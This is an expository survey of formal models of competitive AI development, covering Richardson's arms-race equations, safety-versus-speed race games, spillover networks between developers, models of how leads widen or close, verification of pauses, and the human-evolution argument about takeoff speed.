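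## Theory: how rivals set their effort and caution

The people who run AI projects consider their competitors when they decide how much to spend on research and how many precautions to take. More effort by one project provokes more from its rivals, which provokes still more from the first. This feedback comes from human choices, so it would exist even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

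### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His arms-race model tracks the armaments of two countries, *x* and *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries' armaments grow. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The fatigue coefficients *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of a country's own arms slows its buildup. The grievance terms *g* and *h* push a country to arm regardless of how many arms the other side has.

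If *ab* is greater than *kl*, fatigue outweighs provocation and armaments settle at a steady level. Suppose *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are all 1. When *k* and *l* are 0.8, each country's armaments settle at 5. When *k* and *l* are 1.1, armaments grow without limit. If both countries start from zero, the two cases are similar after one unit of time, with each country's armaments at 0.91 and 1.05, but after 50 units they are at 5 and about 1,470.

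The steady level of 5 is 1 / (1 − 0.8), the same sum as in the chain reaction, with provocation in place of neutrons. Richardson's threshold is separate from the point at which AI's loop strength passes 1. Two companies that kept outbidding each other for staff and chips could be far beyond Richardson's threshold even if their AI systems did no research.

Two countries can enter an arms race even if neither is hostile. When *g* and *h* are changed to −1, so that both countries are content, and *k* and *l* stay at 1.1, the countries disarm if both start with armaments below 10. If both start above 10, each keeps arming because the other does. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people call aggression is defensiveness.

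Smith (2020) points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. With a reaction coefficient of 0.6, for example, any two countries would settle, but three would not, because each reacts to two rivals at once and so has a combined coefficient of 1.2. If each country instead responds only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, armaments always settle. Richardson thought this version inadequate because arms races do happen, though he had no doubt that such rivalry played some part.

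He tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. For every extra £1 million of total spending, the annual increase was about £0.73 million larger, which puts the race well past the threshold. The fit was very close but used only four data points. Smith notes that other causes could produce the same growth, such as a military-industrial complex inside each country or a shared response to a third country. Most surveys of later work find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

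Richardson's model has no budget limit, so a country can spend more than it earns, and no point at which one side wins, so armaments can grow forever. It also leaves out strategy. Neither side anticipates the other's response, and Richardson himself described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith mentions a further objection, from the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, that the model stops being useful when military technology has increasing returns. The strongest side then tends to become more dominant, and there may be several possible equilibria.

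### A race with a prize at the end

An intelligence explosion would supply the finishing line. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong compared a race towards one with the race to build nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of several years between leading states have a precedent. If research sped up enormously once a state reached the explosion, rivals only a few months behind on the calendar could be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals safely, so states would have a strong reason to hurry. (The lead might never become that large if discoveries spread quickly.)

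Shulman and Armstrong also expected competitors to be less cautious. An accident with advanced AI would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mostly to the winner, so each competitor has a reason to accept more risk than the group would want. For example, more computing power would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, but people could no longer supervise them in detail. The states most optimistic about the risks would be the most likely to take the lead.

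Rivalry could also change loop strength itself by reducing supervision. A developer that stops checking its AI's work may get more of that work into the next model, and sooner, but it may also let more mistakes through, which would weaken the loop. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

Shulman and Armstrong argue that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI would be harder to control. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have no rare materials to look for. A state that secretly broke a treaty and set off an intelligence explosion might also become strong enough to withstand any sanctions.

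### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and caution as a game. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

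A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and both know this. If the weaker team drops all precautions, its score is 0.4. The stronger team can then choose a safety level of at most 0.2 and still win, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

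The weaker team has a reason to go this far only if enmity is 1. If enmity is 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety at 0.4. To overtake it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of a success worth 1, which is no better than a 40% chance of a rival's success worth 0.5. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the stronger team can take every precaution. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

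The most surprising finding is that information makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas, for teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
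| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same level of safety, which in the table is total for two teams but 0.8 or 0.4 for five. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a team could be ignorant of its own capability because AI developers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. When teams know one another's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions until the rival no longer gains by cutting further. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is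 less likely to win against many others.

These results depend on strong assumptions. All teams have the same enmity, and their capabilities come from the same range. Each team chooses its safety level once, at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. One reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that a laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their work endangered everyone. Knowing its own capability could then make a team safer. The model also treats capability as fixed, so it covers how competition affects who wins and how safely, but not whether competition makes AI improve faster.

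Another reader objected to the term "arms race", arguing that developers only need to reach superintelligence first. The reply was that less advanced AI is already valuable, so companies have reasons to stay ahead at every stage.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over a number of rounds. Developers earn a small benefit in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Careful developers pay a cost in every round and move at speed 1. Careless ones avoid the cost and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. They may also be caught in any round and earn nothing for it. Others start out careful and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. The 100 developers in the simulated population tend to imitate those who are doing well rather than calculate a best response.

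In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. If carelessness makes a developer *s* times as fast, developers as a group do better by being careful when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. But caution spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At risks between these, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off if everyone were careful.

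The 3 in the formula comes from how rivals share the prize. Setbacks aside, a careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half of it against a careless one. That totals one and a half prizes, three times the half prize a careful developer would win in the same two races.

In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than a distant prize, and caution can spread at levels of risk where it would die out in a short race. When the risk of a setback is 60%, for example, careful developers dominate long races but lose out to careless ones in short races. If real developers behave like this, believing that an intelligence explosion is close could make them less careful, even if the belief is false.

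Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm when the risk is below the lower threshold, because speed then raises average payoffs. They find the same thresholds when a setback also hurts the other developers. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and people outside the race could have much more to lose.

### When self-interest favours restraint

Supporters of racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with two competitors. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, even though each gets less when both race than when both hold back.

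Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture. They argue that racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including loss of control over AI and a preventive war by a country that fears losing, and that the winner would suffer too. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. If, for illustration, racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, holding back would be the best reply to a rival that held back, but racing would still be the best reply to a rival that raced, since 2 is better than 0. They accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that cooperation, or perhaps careful deterrence, could change the rival's choice.

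Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a disaster must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's interests. Two states each choose whether to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Pausing removes that risk. A safe win is worth 1, and uncontrolled superintelligence is a loss of *C*.

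At the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, its formulas predict that two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest will both race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. A moratorium is harder to reach when one state is ahead. If the lead is 0.2 on the paper's capability scale, the leader will pause whenever its rival does, but the rival will keep racing unless *C* is above about 3.6.

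This result is closer to that of Armstrong and colleagues than it looks. Let *W* be the winner's advantage, which is 1 when the loser gets nothing. Rescaling the payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1 combines *W* and *C* into a single number, *W*/(1 + *C*), which is the enmity of the 2013 model. A *C* of 1.6 corresponds to an enmity of 0.39, and a *C* of 8.9 to an enmity of 0.10. In both models, rivals are careful when they think losing is much better than a disaster, so the practical question is whether governments think this.

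Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving toward this position, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes since 2023. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government would rather lose the race than run a 15% risk. Pausing also requires little sacrifice in their model, because if both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely. A moratorium therefore never means giving up superintelligence.

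Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI development without government intervention. They wrote the paper soon after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in September 2026. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety advances at a fixed speed below 1, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

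The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster per unit of time compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × (gain from own capability − loss from rival's capability)

upper cutoff = (1 − safety speed) × gain from own capability

Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Between the two cutoffs, racing and "pacing" are both equilibria. Pacing means that the firms advance only as fast as safety does. Each firm's best choice in this range depends on how it expects the other to respond. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but permanent racing is not.

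In one of the paper's examples, the gain is 2, the loss is 1 and safety moves at half the maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective risk of 0.9, two firms that start level earn about 16% more if both pace than if both race. But if a firm is slightly ahead and its rival never slows down, the firm earns about 1.5% less by slowing down temporarily than by continuing to race.

Pacing is hard for a leader because it has to let its rival catch up. If capability is already too far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much by waiting and prefers to race. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when firms are more patient.

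Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion about information is nearly the opposite of the 2013 paper's. If firms can hide new systems until they deploy them, one firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk is high enough to make pacing worthwhile but too low to deter racing by itself, pacing survives only if the delay before the rival reacts is short. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased systems would therefore help sustain pacing.

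The two results are compatible. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once, so they can use what they know only to compete. Firms that can respond to each other over time can also use that knowledge to make their restraint depend on their rival's.

In this model, no firm can reach a speed above 1, however capable its AI becomes, so a firm that cheats can build only a limited lead during the delay. If better AI also sped up its owner's research, the same delay would produce a larger lead, and the firms would have to detect cheating sooner.

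## Theory: what happens when rivals' improvements feed one another

In the race models above, one developer's progress can frighten or encourage a rival, but it never makes the rival better at research. Real developers learn from one another by reading each other's papers, reusing software, hiring from the same pool of staff and sometimes gaining access to the same models. A spillover is an improvement by one developer that raises the research productivity of another. Through spillovers, one firm's improvement can help a rival develop a better version, which later helps the first firm. The feedback loop may then sustain itself across an industry even if no single firm could sustain it.

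### The network model

Burtsev represents these effects with a grid of numbers that he calls a reproduction matrix. Each row stands for a developer that receives help and each column for a developer that provides it. The entries on the diagonal are the developers' own loop strengths. The other entries show how far one developer's improvement raises another's later progress, relative to how quickly the receiver's research gets harder. For two equal developers, the matrix might look like this:

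| | Improvement at A | Improvement at B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Effect on B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Suppose A makes one unit of improvement. After one round of the loop, this leads to 0.7 units at A and 0.4 at B, or 1.1 in total. In the next round, A gains 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65 and B gains 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.56, for a total of 1.21. Every round multiplies the total by 1.1. Without the links between A and B, A's improvement would lead to 0.7 units, then 0.49, then 0.34, and eventually die out.

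The number 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the improvements multiply each round once they settle into a steady pattern. It serves as the whole group's loop strength, and the group is self-amplifying when that strength exceeds 1. If both links fall by half, to 0.2, the group's loop strength falls to 0.9 and the extra improvements die out again.

Links between two developers strengthen the group's loop only if each learns from the other. When both have the same loop strength of their own, the group's loop strength is that shared value plus the square root of the product of the two links. If A learns from B at 0.8 and B learns nothing from A, the product is zero and the group's loop strength stays at each developer's own 0.7, even though the links add up to the same total as before. A laggard that only copies the leader may catch up, but it doesn't raise the group's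 loop strength.

Weak links can be enough if there are many of them. If loop strength is 0.7 inside each developer and 0.1 between every pair, two developers have a group loop strength of 0.8, four reach exactly 1, and five reach 1.1. This assumes that each newcomer has something to teach the others. It also assumes, as Burtsev's equations do, that a developer's research gets harder only through its own progress. If B's discovery uses up an idea that A was about to find, the link from B to A is weaker than it appears. Nobody has measured these links, and Burtsev lists them among the quantities researchers still need to estimate.

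A group can therefore cross the threshold when none of its members could alone. But the difference between 0.7 and 1.1 comes from connecting the developers, not from making them rivals. Two laboratories that shared everything would presumably have stronger links than two that were competing. Whether competition itself causes a crossing depends on how it changes the numbers in the matrix.

### What competition changes

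The most visible effect of rivalry is more effort. In Burtsev's minimal model, extra money and staff do not change loop strength, but they can bring forward the date when it passes 1. By his formulas, this happens after a little under three years in his weakly supercritical scenario, and doubling the effort would roughly halve the wait. Rivalry would then make the crossing happen sooner, but it would have happened anyway.

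Outside the minimal model, effort can affect the loop too. Burtsev notes that more computing power could strengthen the loop by helping more of the AI's work reach the next model. But if AI systems produce ideas faster than people can review and test them, a smaller fraction of those ideas will be useful.

Delegation affects loop strength more directly. Suppose a developer's loop strength would be 1.4 if all the benefit of its AI's work reached the next model, but only half does, so its loop strength is 0.7. If fear of a rival persuades the developer to delegate more of its research to the AI, and 72% of the benefit now reaches the next model, its loop strength passes 1 even without links to the rival. If it has links of 0.2 with an equally strong rival that also delegates more, 58% is enough for the pair to cross the threshold. Delegating more out of fear of a rival is the most plausible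 way for rivalry itself to cause a crossing, as long as the mistakes that people no longer catch do not cancel the gain.

Competitors may also release new systems sooner, which shortens the generation time. For a group, as for a single developer, a shorter generation time speeds up a loop that is already self-amplifying but cannot make any other loop self-amplifying.

Secrecy weakens the loop between developers. A developer that expects a small lead to become decisive has good reason to stop publishing and to restrict access to its models. Governments can also slow the spread of discoveries, and *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) mentions export controls and limits on academic collaboration. A fierce race could therefore strengthen each developer's own loop while cutting the links between them. If each developer's own loop strength in the example rose from 0.7 to 0.8 but the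 strength of the links fell from 0.4 to 0.15, the group's loop strength would drop from 1.1 to 0.95.

Rivals that keep secrets also repeat one another's work. If this always wastes a third of their effort, the effect is the same as having a smaller budget, and the threshold does not move. But a developer learns nothing from a rival's discovery that it has already made itself, so duplication can also weaken the links between rivals.

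### Three invented networks

Burtsev shows how these effects might combine in three networks, all based on the weakly supercritical scenario. In that scenario, AGI takes 12.9 years and ASI another 11.8. The times below are for the first developer in each network to reach each level.

| Network | Effort | Feedback delay | Where the loop is strong | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
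| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | Inside the leading laboratory, which starts at exactly 1 | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | Between developers, all below 1 on their own | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 year | Between the leading blocs, for a group loop strength of about 1.15 | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

Global competition involves 50% more effort than the open ecosystem and reaches AGI nine months earlier, but it reaches ASI ten months later. This fits the idea that links matter more than effort once the loop is strong, but the support is weak because Burtsev changes the effort, the delay and the matrix together, and he chose every number for illustration. The closed and global networks also start at or above the threshold, whereas the scenario behind them starts at 0.75, so they would be expected to get there sooner. Burtsev also includes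 no network without rivals for comparison.

### Whether a lead widens or closes

A group can be self-amplifying even as the gap between its members closes. In the two-developer example, A's initial improvement puts it one unit ahead of B. After one round, the difference between their gains is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and after two rounds it is 0.09, even though the total keeps growing. Each round multiplies the total by the developers' own loop strength plus the link, and the difference by their own loop strength minus the link. For a lead to widen by itself, each developer's own loop strength must therefore exceed the link by more than 1. If each developer's own loop strength is 1.3 and the link is 0.2, the total grows by a factor of 1.5 each round and the lead by a factor of 1.1.

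Spillovers make it easier for the industry as a whole to cross the threshold at which it accelerates, but harder for the leader to cross the separate threshold at which it escapes its rivals.

### Decisive economic advantage

The second threshold is the subject of a RAND report. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies through the gaps between them: in the quality of their technology (*T*), in how widely they deploy AI (*D*) and in hardware (*H*). Each gap is a difference in logarithms. Zero means that the two are level, and 0.5 means that the leader is about 65% ahead. Once any temporary head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

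d*T*/d*t* = *pT* + *q* × (the smaller of *D* and *H*)

d*D*/d*t* = *rT* − *sD* − *u* × (the excess of *D* over *H*, if any)

d*H*/d*t* = *vY* − *wH*

*Y* is the income gap, which equals *T* + *D* if investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both economies. The leader learns from using AI (*q*), better technology encourages wider deployment (*r*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*v*). The follower's catch-up in deployment (*s*) and hardware (*w*) counteracts these effects, as does a shortage of hardware, which holds deployment back (*u*).

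The remaining coefficient, *p*, describes how the technology gap changes by itself. If *p* is negative, knowledge leaks to the follower faster than the leader's better AI can extend the lead. If *p* is positive, the existing gap causes further widening. Sytsma calls a positive *p* an intelligence explosion, but *p* describes the gap between the two economies, not the speed of AI progress. In an industry with strong spillovers, progress could accelerate by itself while *p* stayed negative.

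A decisive economic advantage, in Sytsma's sense, exists when such feedback keeps widening the gaps and nothing the follower can do will restore the balance soon enough to matter. A positive *p* is sufficient for the gaps to widen but not necessary. If *p* is negative, call its size the leak rate. When hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen if

*qr* > leak rate × *s*

The leader's learning from deployment then outruns the follower's imitation. When hardware is scarce, they widen if

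*qv* > leak rate × (*w* − *v*)

In that case, the leader spends its extra income on chips that the follower cannot afford. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, *q* and *r* are 0.9, *v* is 0.1, and the leak rate, *s* and *w* are all 0.2 a year. On its own, a leak of that size would halve the technology gap in three and a half years, yet the lead widens. By these formulas, the leak rate would have to exceed 0.9 to close the gaps when hardware is scarce, and about 4 when it is plentiful.

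Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each and drew the coefficients at random from wide ranges. In 21% of the runs, the system was stable, meaning that leads eventually fade. In 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the other 28%, the system was unstable, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start hardly changed how often leads faded, but it made hundredfold gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs with such a gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one.

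These shares depend heavily on the range for *p*, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50. An even draw from that range makes *p* positive in about five runs out of eight, and those runs diverge whatever the other coefficients are. Nearly 80% of them ended in a hundredfold gap, accounting for 1,942 of the 2,024 such gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 runs in which *p* was negative and knowledge leaked away, only 82, or about 5%, ended in a hundredfold gap.

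The top of the range, 0.50, is weakly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research would quadruple this rate for the leader alone. Sytsma also assumes that half of the extra progress counts towards technology quality and that a quarter of that remains as a lasting gap after imitation, which gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4, or 0.53. But this calculation implies that the gap widens by a constant amount each year, whereas *p* widens it in proportion to its size. The two agree only when *T* is 1, where the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. When *T* is larger, the gap in the simulations grows faster than the calculation supports.

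There are other reasons to read the hundredfold gaps as an upper end. The model's coefficients never change, so the follower does not try harder as it falls behind. Sytsma notes that if the forces of catch-up grew with the gap, the gap would become very large but stay finite instead of widening forever. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and is a perfect substitute for human labour.

The follower's ability to prevent a large gap also depends on *p*. Sytsma repeated the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware once the leader was five times as rich. Medium-strength measures prevented the hundredfold gap in 6% of the runs with a positive *p* and 68% of the others. Even strong measures prevented it in only about 12% of the runs with a positive *p*, or about a quarter if the follower acted earlier.

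### How long a follower takes to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a simpler equation for the follower and measures leads in months:

follower's speed = *a* + *c* × gap

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *c* is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Learning can bring the follower level with the leader but not take it past. If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower draws level after

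catch-up time = ln(1 + *c* × gap / *a*) / *c*

A follower that is six months behind and has been keeping pace will catch a halted leader in six months if all of its progress is its own work. If 80% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas, it will need about 12 months, because there is less to copy the closer it gets. A leader can therefore stop for longer without being caught when its rival depends on its ideas.

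If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*c*. Suppose the follower's own research adds 0.1 units of capability a month (*a*) and it copies 10% of the gap each month (*c*). If the leader advances 0.5 units a month, the follower settles 4 units behind, which is 8 months. If the leader doubles its speed to 1 unit a month, the follower settles 9 units behind, which is 9 months. The lag never exceeds ten months, however fast the leader goes. An intelligence explosion could therefore enormously widen a lead in capability while barely changing it in time, which is why Shulman and Armstrong worried about rivals only a few months apart.

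Gan's full model adds growing computing power and AI that speeds up research. The leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, covering the second half of the capability scale in the last three months. Gan assumes this acceleration, so the model cannot show whether rivalry would cause it. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research would be only 13% as fast as the leader's. The leader could therefore cut research's share of its computing power from 50% to about 0.9% and stay ahead. If the leader cut it to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

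In this model the follower copies 10.6% of the gap each month, which would halve the gap in six and a half months even if the follower did no research. At the fastest leak rate in Sytsma's range, halving it would take 2.3 years. The two rates are not quite the same quantity, since *p* also includes whatever the leader's AI adds to the lead. But Gan's figure is equivalent to a leak rate of about 1.3 a year, high enough to close the gaps in the illustrative case above once hardware became scarce. Much of the disagreement about whether leads last is about diffusion. Neither rate is a measurement, however. Gan chose *a* and *c* to fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With these values, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader. In the simpler constant-speed version, that share would be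 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

### A pause with a time limit

The clock in the paper's title starts when both countries agree to pause. Their capabilities stop growing, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a follower that secretly resumes research catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two years.

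To deter cheating, inspectors have to be likely enough to find a secret programme before it catches up. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. The chance of discovery per month must then be at least

ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] / catch-up time = 0.383 / catch-up time

At the inspection cost in the example, neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056 a month. The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection would delay this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent an agreement from starting. If both sides also committed to the same safety research, restraint would be worth slightly more and the agreement could last 25.5 months.

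The next table shows how the result depends on diffusion. In the first four rows, the follower starts six months behind and at the same speed, but does more of its research itself. In the last row, the follower has as much computing power as the leader.

| Share of progress from the leader | Own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after two years | Agreement can last until |
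|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | month 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | month 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | month 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | never starts |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | never starts |

By contrast, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months if the follower does not make up for the loss. Better security would therefore give the leader more time at first, but the leader could lose that time if the follower responded by building up its own research.

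A follower that overtakes a paused leader may still lose the race. In the main version of the model, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower slows down once it has nothing left to copy. The time limit matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it against its rival before either of them reaches the milestone. The payoffs are also invented, as Gan acknowledges, so the dates illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how long a real agreement would last.

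### Trading knowledge for restraint

Rivals can also bargain over spillovers. In a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager model a race in which research progress is partly random, knowledge accumulates, and some new technologies turn out to harm everyone. The leader can offer to share some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy and those countries agree not to build nuclear weapons.

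Paying the laggard to stop racing often fails, though it would be simpler than sharing knowledge. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that knowledge-sharing bargains can work even if neither side can fully monitor the other.

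The outcome depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind may be willing to drop out. If those benefits are larger and the prize for reaching transformative AI first is high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions, the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

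A bargain of this kind removes duplicated work and some of the pressure to hurry, but it also strengthens a link in Burtsev's matrix. Suppose each side is at 0.7. If the leader shares knowledge that is useful for AI research and nothing comes back, the pair's loop strength stays at 0.7. If the laggard learns from the leader at 0.8 and its permitted research helps the leader at 0.2, the square root of their product adds 0.4, which brings the pair back to 1.1. An agreement to end a race could therefore push the group over the threshold, depending on which discoveries the two sides share.

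## Evidence from evolution and from programs that compete with each other

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so people who expect AI to advance abruptly often point to cases where competition seems to have already produced intelligence. These include human evolution and self-play, in which computer programs learn by playing against copies of themselves.

### A small difference in brains

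The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated a few million years ago. The two species still have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in a written discussion of Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the impact on their environment. If AI works the same way, a system only slightly better designed than its predecessor could be far more powerful, and this discontinuity would not require a feedback loop.

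Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that later mattered. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes, he argues that the task chimpanzees face has little to do with technology, science or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for a very long time. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so he expects usefulness to grow more smoothly. One reader of the essay compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then picks up abstract algebra quickly, an abrupt improvement that happens only because algebra was never the aim.

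Yudkowsky answers that this explains why evolution was late, but not why such a small change was enough. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet brains it had shaped for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people could also do nuclear physics and metallurgy. He concludes that some small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must bring many abilities at once, no matter what process is searching for it. He concedes that the path may look different when people aim for generality directly, and that large language models seem to follow a somewhat smoother one.

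*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point more cautiously. Evolution can only take small steps, so a rapid rise in ability suggests that there are "cliffs", where a small change in design makes a large difference. The essay treats this as weak evidence for jumps in AI. A reader replied that evolution may have begun to select for intelligence only recently. Growth since then could have been quite steady, and fast only by the standards of evolution, in which case the human example is little evidence for or against jumps in AI.

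Christiano's reply also requires AI developers to notice the simple improvements that evolution missed. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* doubts that they always will, and mentions the years in which most AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. The essay also offers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, with rough probabilities:

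- Evolution overlooked something useful (45%). Language needs both a speaker and a listener, for example, so a single animal gains little from being the first to have it.
- Culture is not worth much until a species is already good at other things (40%).
- Culture requires complicated mental abilities of its own (15%).

Only the first explanation clearly supports Christiano. The second would allow a jump even if someone had been selecting for culture from the start. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time. On average, the chain of copying then breaks at the tenth learner. At 95%, it breaks at the twentieth, so a small gain in accuracy doubles how long the skill survives. (Another reader pointed out that some skills are much easier to copy than others. The number of skills a species can keep might then rise gradually, even if each one becomes learnable quite suddenly.)

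Culture could explain how similar brains produced such different results. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes how what most animals learn is lost when they die, while humans pass part of it on. It is unclear whether AI will take a similar step. Developers already reuse code, data and published results from one model to the next, but most of what a deployed system works out during a task is lost when the task ends.

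The human example shows that a small change in design can have enormous effects. But it is a single case that fits the arguments on both sides, so it gives no basis for estimating how likely such a jump is in AI.

### Arms races between brains

The growth of the human brain may have been a feedback loop. Over about two million years, brain volume rose from 400–500 cubic centimetres to 1,300–1,500. The brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) argues that an organ that uses so much energy could hardly have kept growing for so long unless each expansion favoured the next.

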